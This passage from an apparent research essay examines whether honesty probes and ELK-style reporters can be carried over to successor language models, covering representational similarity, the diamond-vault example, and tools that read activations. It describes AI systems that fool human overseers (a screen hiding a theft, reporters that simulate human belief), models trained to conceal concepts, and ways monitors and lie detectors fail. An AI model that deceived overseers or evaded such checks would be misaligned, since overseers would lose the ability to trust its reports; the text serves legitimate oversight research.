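They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found a similar but milder effect. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks performed about equally well, but their representations had a correlation of only 0.55 after alignment. However, the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so the outputs weren't close. Each representation also had only two numbers, which leaves little room for each cluster to lie near all the related ones. In experiments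 on synthetic data, wider networks had closer output distributions and more similar representations.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, the follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), identifies logit distance as a better measure of closeness. A small logit distance does guarantee that a linear map nearly fits. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) that a model converts into probabilities. The squared logit distance, d², is the average squared difference between two models' logits, after centring them to sum to zero for each input. For the picture of the cat, d² is about 42, although the KL divergence is 0.0045.

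If every probability in both models is at least τ, then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. Even for a KL divergence of 0.001, the bound on d² is at least 23,000, which is useless in practice.

The follow-up also proves that if a linear probe reads a concept perfectly in the first model, the best linear probe in the second has an error, measured as a KL divergence, of at most ½c²d². The constant c depends on the weights needed to build the old probe from the first model's label vectors, and it is large if those vectors hardly vary along the direction the probe reads. A truth direction with little influence on the next token would have a large c, so the guarantee for it would be weak.

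To test the practical consequences, Nielsen and colleagues used distillation, training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher". The teacher represented each bird picture with ten numbers, which encoded the bird's class and an attribute such as the colour of its crest. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence classified the birds well, but linear probes for the attribute scored only slightly above the chance level of 3 per cent. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, one version of the method brought probe accuracy to within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

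The students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher, so some of their advantage may come from imitating it more closely. Still, a developer who trains a successor partly on its predecessor's outputs has good reason to try matching logits, which requires nothing extra when the developer has both models.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can also produce the same output for every input and still be organised very differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues demonstrate this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) with networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's entire behaviour, and each neuron's activity can be plotted as a picture too.

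One of their networks draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures form an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Looking at the activity along other axes didn't reveal a hidden order.

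Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job in different places, and entangled because changing one thing also disturbs unrelated things. They suspect that large models have the same problem. This doesn't contradict linear identifiability, which covers only the last layer of models that assign probabilities to many labels.

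The skull is clear evidence that behaviour doesn't determine internal organisation, but it is much weaker evidence about successive language models. A network that draws one picture gains little from reusing a mechanism, whereas a language model is trained on arithmetic, for example, in many contexts. Kumar and colleagues think more data is the most likely remedy for fractured representations, though they doubt it will be enough. They also compare gradient descent with a search guided by people, but successive language models all learn by gradient descent, so two of them might have similar representations even if both are fractured.

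Kumar and colleagues' examples from large models are suggestive at best. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They reply that a model can remain fractured even when its answers are right. This is true, as the skull shows, but it also means that correct answers can't be evidence against the hypothesis. Studies of models' internal workings are better evidence, and Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a network trained on the board game Othello relied on many narrow rules about particular squares.

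If large models represent truth with separate mechanisms for different subjects, such as one for geography and another for computer code, a map that translates the first into a successor model may miss the second. The specialised truth directions that Azizian and colleagues found are consistent with this, although they could have other causes.

### Whether human concepts are short in an AI's terms

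The natural abstraction hypothesis, the general form of the optimistic view, holds that many different kinds of mind living in the same world will come to use roughly the same concepts. Wentworth believes it is probably right. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he looks for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would make them match those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the hypothesis and expects a strong AI to think in concepts that are fundamentally alien to people.

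The disagreement is mainly about how long the translation would be. "Green" can be defined exactly in a language that starts from "grue" and "bleen", but the definition has to include the year 2050. Similarly, a faithful translation of "honest" into an AI's terms might exist but be enormously long. Developers would then need great precision to train an AI on the right concept, because many shorter concepts would fit every example they could provide just as well.

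Wentworth considers an extreme case in which human concepts have no faithful translation. An AI couldn't robustly follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. It might care about "humans" in its own sense of the word and replace us with something that fits that sense better. Interpretability would yield only rough correlations that break down in new situations. He would then find a 99 per cent probability of doom reasonable. If translations are faithful and fairly short, however, most technical approaches to alignment remain possible. He gives Yudkowsky's position a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent.

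Yudkowsky's reply is less absolute than the position Wentworth attributes to him. He would not be surprised to find a recognisable concept of electrons in an AI, because that concept helps to predict the natural world. He expects human and AI concepts to differ more when they concern possible actions, and most when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, people call something "easy to understand" if it takes them little effort, so an AI that has nothing corresponding to effort may lack that category.

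Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, argues that an AI that predicts people would need some of their reflective concepts anyway. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps a person predict students' mistakes. Similarly, representing the values people are trying to describe helps an AI predict what they will say about them. This is plausible, but it would give the AI a concept of human honesty, which it might not apply to its own reports.

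Honest reports involve both kinds of concept. Whether Paris is in France is a fact about the world that a good predictor needs. An honest report also depends on what the model represents as true, which is a fact about the model and so belongs with the concepts Yudkowsky expects to match worst. But he is comparing people with AIs. Two language models with similar architectures may well have more similar reflective concepts than a person and a language model do, which would make a developer's task easier than the one in dispute.

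The theorem on natural latents can't settle the matter, because it shows when a translation exists but doesn't limit how long that translation is. Yudkowsky also suspects that the main disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably direct an AI towards any intended goal, even when a short translation exists. Wentworth answers that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either.

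### A successor that predicts better

Both theorems require the two models to make equal predictions, but a successor that predicts better than its predecessor must assign different probabilities to at least some texts. A wider representation violates another premise of linear identifiability, as does a new way of splitting text into tokens.

Disagreement between the two models causes only limited problems at the last layer. The proof works for one text at a time, and the matrix depends only on the token vectors, so the same map holds for every text on which the models agree. Where they disagree, the map carries over the successor's odds. In the toy case, suppose the old model represents some program as (0, 0), with equal odds for all three tokens, while the successor represents it as (6, 0). Translating back by halving the first number and doubling the second gives (3, 0), which strongly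 favours "sound". The old coordinates now express the successor's better prediction, as a developer would want. The difference in width is not a problem either, because mapping from the wider model to the narrower one requires inverting only the old matrix L. However, all of this applies only to information that is already in the output.

Natural latents require the two models to agree only about the chosen observables, and they may differ on everything else. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to general relativity, which has to reproduce the predictions of Newton's theory of gravity wherever those were correct. They assume exact agreement, but for a yes-or-no concept a small difference is tolerable. Suppose two batches of evidence about whether a program is flawed give different verdicts in 1 per cent of cases under the old model's probabilities. If no event's probability differs by more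 than 0.02 between the two models, the verdicts differ in at most 3 per cent of cases under the successor's probabilities. If the successor's latent also mediates between the batches, it leaves at most 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's verdict. Close agreement is enough here, but not for linear identifiability, because here the translation can be any function.

Redundancy is the more worrying premise, because better predictions may reveal that an old concept combined two different things. Perhaps the old model's data suggested that flawed programs both fail their tests and attract complaints from users, so either kind of evidence was enough to identify them. The successor might learn that security flaws often cause neither test failures nor complaints, and that many complaints concern programs that work as designed. "Flawed according to the tests" and "flawed according to the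 users" are then separate concepts, and neither includes the unnoticed security flaws. The developer has to decide which one the old probe was meant to measure, and can't use the old model's representations to do so, because its training never separated the two.

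## An honest reporter and its successor: the eliciting latent knowledge problem

Training can fail to separate two concepts even before a model is replaced. A developer may train a model to answer questions about what it represents, but can grade only the answers that people can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the resulting problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report facts that it represents but doesn't reveal in its ordinary output.

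### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. The system's core is a predictor, which takes a camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many series of actions through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

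Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One series of actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still on its pedestal. People would approve of the video. But the predictor could hardly have predicted the picture on the screen without somehow representing the screen, so the information that the diamond is gone should be somewhere inside the predictor.

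To extract this information, the developer adds a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The developer trains the reporter on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hopes it will also answer correctly where they are unsure. Christiano and colleagues say this training could produce either a direct translator, which answers from what the predictor represents, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video.

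The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers throughout the training data, so they have the same loss. If people mislabel a few examples, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

This doesn't show that training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. A method they reject might still work on most real models.

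### Two descriptions of one room

A direct translator has to convert the predictor's description of the world into a person's. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The predictor might instead represent what is at each point in space. The translation would then be a rule for searching those points for a diamond and naming its location in the person's terms.

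Write z for the predictor's state, t for the translation into human terms, v(z) for the predicted video, and h for the conclusion a person draws from a video. The two reporters then compute:

- direct translator: t(z)
- human simulator: h(v(z))

If a safe diamond and a screen produce the same video, h(v(z)) must be the same for both, however clearly the predictor distinguishes them.

A penalty on complexity may not favour the direct translator as predictors grow. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but h depends only on people and stays the same size. The translation t may get longer, with no obvious limit, as the predictor's terms move further from ours. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computing time, because a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. They are most worried about messy mismatches, in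 which the predictor's terms are neither more detailed nor more general than ours and have no short explanation.

Replacing the predictor changes t but leaves h unchanged. A human simulator only needs to find the predicted video in the new model, while a direct translator depends on many details of the old one. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A developer should therefore be a little suspicious of a reporter that carries over to a new model without difficulty.

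### Reading a successor through an old reporter

Suppose the developer has a reporter for the old model and good reasons to trust it. Applying it to the successor takes four steps.

1. Fit an affine map from the successor's representations to the old model's by direct matching, on inputs that include situations in which the hidden facts differ from the visible ones.
2. Test the map on new inputs. Besides the average error, compare the old reporter's answers on the old model's own vectors with its answers on the translated ones.
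3. For a new question, run the successor, translate its representation and give the result to the old reporter.
4. Translate the result back into the successor's space and compare it with the original vector. If a lot is missing, withhold the answer.

The first step also requires choosing which layers to match. Most earlier work paired layers at similar relative depths. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learn which layers correspond along with the map between activations. Across 42 ordered pairs of seven models from three families, their method reconstructed the target model's activations more faithfully than earlier methods, and the maps could transfer probes and steering vectors.

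In a toy version of the vault, the old model uses two numbers. The first is 1 if the model represents the diamond as in place, and the second is 1 if the camera will show a diamond. The successor uses three numbers. The first is 1 if no theft by a familiar method has taken place, the second is 1 if the diamond is in place, and the third is 1 if the camera will show a diamond. The old model does not distinguish between the successor's first two conditions, because it represents only familiar methods of theft.

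The map is fitted on the first three events in this table. The old reporter is a direct translator that answers "yes, the diamond is there" if the first number is above 0.5 and "no" if it is below. The last column gives the answers of a human simulator, which reads the camera number.

| Event | Old model | Successor | Successor, mapped back | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
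| Quiet night | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| Open robbery | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | no | no |
| Robbery behind a screen | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | no | yes |
| Theft through a memory fault | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (½, 1) | undecided | yes |

The old model represented the robbery hidden behind a screen. A person watching the video would notice nothing, but the translated reporter correctly answers that the diamond is gone. Nobody had to label any events for the successor, so in this case the procedure works as the developer intended.

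The last event adapts an attack imagined by Christiano and colleagues, in which a little-known property of transistors corrupts the vault's memory under conditions that look harmless. Only the successor represents this trick. Its first two numbers were equal in all three fitting events, so the map could compute the old "in place" from either number or any mixture of them. Least squares with a penalty on large weights uses half of each, which puts the result exactly on the threshold. The answer would be right if the map used only the second number and wrong if it used only the first.

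The last step, mapping back to the successor's representation, helps here. The natural map turns (½, 1) into (½, ½, 1), which is clearly different from the successor's actual (1, 0, 1). The developer learns that the successor represents something the old model didn't, but not what it is. In a real model this mismatch would be harder to spot, because a fitted map always loses some information, even on ordinary text.

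### Readers that work on several models

Several recent systems resemble the reporter in this procedure. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions in plain English about another model's activation vectors, which are inserted into the prompt. In one test, the trained language model has to recover secret words from models trained to hide them.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) comes closest to reusing such a reader on a new model. A small network, the adapter, converts a model's vectors into inputs that the reader can process. In one experiment, the researchers trained a reader built from Qwen3 4B on vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, then froze it and trained only a new adapter for a different model, the instruction-trained Qwen3 4B. The reader's answers overlapped with the reference answers about as much as those of a reader trained fully for that model (0.260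 against 0.254 on one measure and 0.347 against 0.344 on another). The reader and the new model both came from the Qwen3 family, which may have helped.

The experiment doesn't test for honesty. The questions are about the content of short texts, such as a person's profession or the gist of a passage, and training begins by having the adapter and the reader reconstruct the text from the vector. The reader could therefore do well by recovering the text and answering as a person who had read it would, which is how a human simulator works.

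### Popular beliefs translate too

If separately trained models converge on a representation of what is true, they probably also converge on a representation of what people would believe. Both help to predict text, and the second may help more, because people write what they think is true. In the toy vault, the camera number translates perfectly, but "in place" becomes ambiguous.

The best reply is that the old reporter already reads one of the two concepts, so fitting the map doesn't require choosing between them. If the fitting data include robberies behind screens, a reporter that read "in place" in the old model will still read "in place" in the successor. The map is fitted to the old model's vectors rather than to human answers, so the fitting doesn't favour human opinion. A developer who instead trained a new reporter for the successor would have to use human answers again, and would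 again risk getting a human simulator.

This is an advantage of translation, and it holds for any concept the old model represented clearly. But it means the translated reporter can't be more honest than the old one.

### Fitting the map where the answers agree

Suppose the fitting data for the toy vault contain only quiet nights and open robberies. The successor's three numbers are equal in every example, so the map with the smallest weights gives each number a weight of ⅓. The robbery behind a screen scores ⅓, so the reporter still answers "no". The theft through a memory fault scores ⅔, so the reporter wrongly answers "yes".

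Since the map needs no labels, the developer can respond by adding difficult inputs to the fitting data, including ones that no person understands. This works when the old model correctly represented something that people didn't know, but it backfires when the old model was wrong. If thefts through a memory fault are added to the three original events, the old model's vector for them is (1, 1), and the only map that fits all four computes "in place" from the successor's first number alone, which reproduces the old model's mistake. Leaving out inputs on which the two models make different predictions wouldn't help, because both correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond after these thefts.

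Training the map on more data can therefore make it ignore what the successor has learned. The developer would do better to choose difficult inputs for which there is independent evidence that the old model was right, but this requires some of the labelling that translation was supposed to avoid.

The reporter may also depend on the kind of case it was trained on. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained lie detectors on models that had been instructed to deceive, and tested them on other kinds of lie in Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The detectors did much worse on some of these, and more training data could make them worse still. One plausible reason is that they had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, a fault that no map between models can repair.

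A map between two models can itself reduce a probe's accuracy, even when the map seems to fit. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used linear maps to apply one model's probe for important reasoning steps to another model. Accuracy fell even though the mapped vectors had a high cosine similarity with the real ones. The two models may represent importance differently, or the maps may have failed to preserve the few directions the probe used.

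### A reporter that was simulating all along

If the old reporter was a human simulator, the translated one will be too. Both reporters will answer correctly in every case people can check and fail on the robbery hidden behind a screen, so a successful transfer can't show whether the old reporter was honest.

The developer can look for such a reporter by staging events. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. In one variant, based on an idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a robber puts up the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator should report every theft, while a human simulator will switch from "gone" to "safe" once the video no longer shows the screen going up.

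Staged events can't rule out a human simulator that reasons better than any actual person. Such a reporter might check for every trick that a human operator could think of, and miss only tricks that rely on something no human knows. Comparing several reporters doesn't rule out human simulators either. As the Alignment Research Center points out, if training favours them, most of the reporters will be human simulators and will agree with one another.

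*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes a different approach to getting an honest reporter in the first place. The 2026 paper trains a language model on evaluations of varying quality, labels each one with the evaluator's quality, and then asks for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. Some prize entries had proposed similar ideas, and the Alignment Research Center objected that the model may learn only how the evaluations in its training data came about. Nothing in its training would then lead it to give true answers for an evaluator better than any that produced the data.

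One can say in the old reporter's defence that this risk exists with or without a successor, and that an old reporter has a track record. Some thefts that nobody could detect at the time are discovered later, for example because the screen tears. After a year, the developer can compare the reporter's earlier answers with what has since been discovered, which is impossible for a new reporter. The record is biased, though, because it leaves out the best-hidden thefts.

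Tests for hidden knowledge also go out of date as models improve. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests tools that describe a model's activations in words, using attributes of a text that Qwen3 8B seems to represent but can't reliably state. With those descriptions, Qwen3 8B identified the attributes more accurately than it did from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the same questions hardly tested for hidden knowledge in that model. A developer who moves a reporter to a stronger model will need new questions to check it.

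### The successor's own statements

Even a perfect translated reporter does not change the successor's own answers. The successor may output to a user that the diamond is safe while the reporter, applied to the successor, indicates that it is gone. The user will not see the reporter's answer unless the developer shows it to them.

Christiano and colleagues would not regard this as a failure, since they wanted a separate output that answers questions truthfully. A developer can use that output to block a plan, or to find the topics on which the model's statements don't match its representations. Using it as a training signal is riskier. A successor rewarded for agreeing with the reporter could become more honest, or its representations could change until the reporter no longer reads them correctly, and its score would rise in both cases. To tell which had happened, the developer would need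 a separate test of honesty that was not used in training.

A reporter's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, since another tool may find it easily. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examined models that had been fine-tuned to conceal one of five concepts. Simple probes could find the hidden concept across many kinds of prompt and two training methods, but fine-tuned oracles missed particular concepts.

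### The case for small steps

A translation between two models is much easier to check than one between a model and people. An affine map from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B has about 8.3 million weights, less than 0.1% of the larger model's parameters. The developer can test it on every token of any text, because both models produce a vector for each one. The developer can test a translation into human concepts only on questions that people can answer.

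The Alignment Research Center received several proposals that exploit the similarity between successive models. The developer trains a series of increasingly strong predictors and adapts the reporter to each one, preferring the smallest change. To see why this might work, suppose a human simulator has a complexity of 100 units, while a direct translator has a complexity of 30 units for the first model and 20 more for each new one. The sixth model's direct translator would have a complexity of 130 units, so a developer who started from nothing and preferred simplicity would get the human simulator. But a developer who already had the fifth model's direct translator could update it by adding only 20 units, and would have no reason to switch to the human simulator.

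This argument fails if a model acquires a fundamentally new way of predicting. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. One predictor could track every cell, and another could track gliders, which are patterns that move across the grid. There may be no intermediate predictor between the two. Even if a new model relies on gliders only slightly at first, its direct translator immediately needs a complete account of them. If that account takes 150 units, adding a human simulator for the new part takes fewer. The likely result is a mixed reporter that is honest about whatever the model represents in the old way and simulates people for the rest.

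A fitted map leaves out the same change, because the old model's space can't represent it. Frequent small releases reduce the chance of a large jump between two models, but they can't prevent one.

There is some evidence that a stronger model can make good use of a weaker one's imperfect answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets, training the strong model in each pair on the weak model's labels. The trained models did better on questions that only the strong model could otherwise get right than on questions that only the weak model could. The weak labels had mostly brought out knowledge the strong model already had. A developer might therefore use a translated reporter's answers as initial training labels for a new reporter. However, the study used questions with known answers, and if the old reporter were always wrong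 about some kind of theft, the new one might learn the error.

Christiano and colleagues were fairly optimistic in 2021. Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that the worst-case problem can be solved. The prize contest drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center described a counterexample to each main type.

### New words for concepts that people lack

If the successor has a concept that neither the old model nor people have, there is nothing to translate it into. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for such concepts. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to grow as machines surpass people, and reject the view that larger models will close it automatically. Their best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess, where researchers extracted new concepts from the program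 AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

To add a word to a language model, the developer freezes the model and trains only the new word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the input. The training data are prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer", paired with answers that show the concept. A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tried this on Gemma 3 4B and then asked the model what each word meant. To check the explanation, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how far each version moved the model from its normal behaviour (0 per cent) to that of the training examples (100 per cent):

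| Concept | New word | Model's long explanation | First synonym it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

An explanation that works on the model may still mislead a person. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A reader would expect garbled text and might not suspect that the answers were false.

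In an earlier informal experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The odd meaning of "lack" carried over to a second model without any fitted map, although both models come from Google and may have learned it from similar data.

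A new word's embedding is specific to one model, but the examples that define the word are ordinary text, so a developer can use them to teach it to the next model. Examples are hard to find when nobody understands the concept yet. In one experiment, a stronger Gemini model selected them, and Gemma learned to use a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability. Showing Gemma a few examples in the prompt generally didn't work. For the theft through a memory fault, the successor could similarly select events that it represents as unlike any familiar theft. People would still have to study those events to discover what the word meant.
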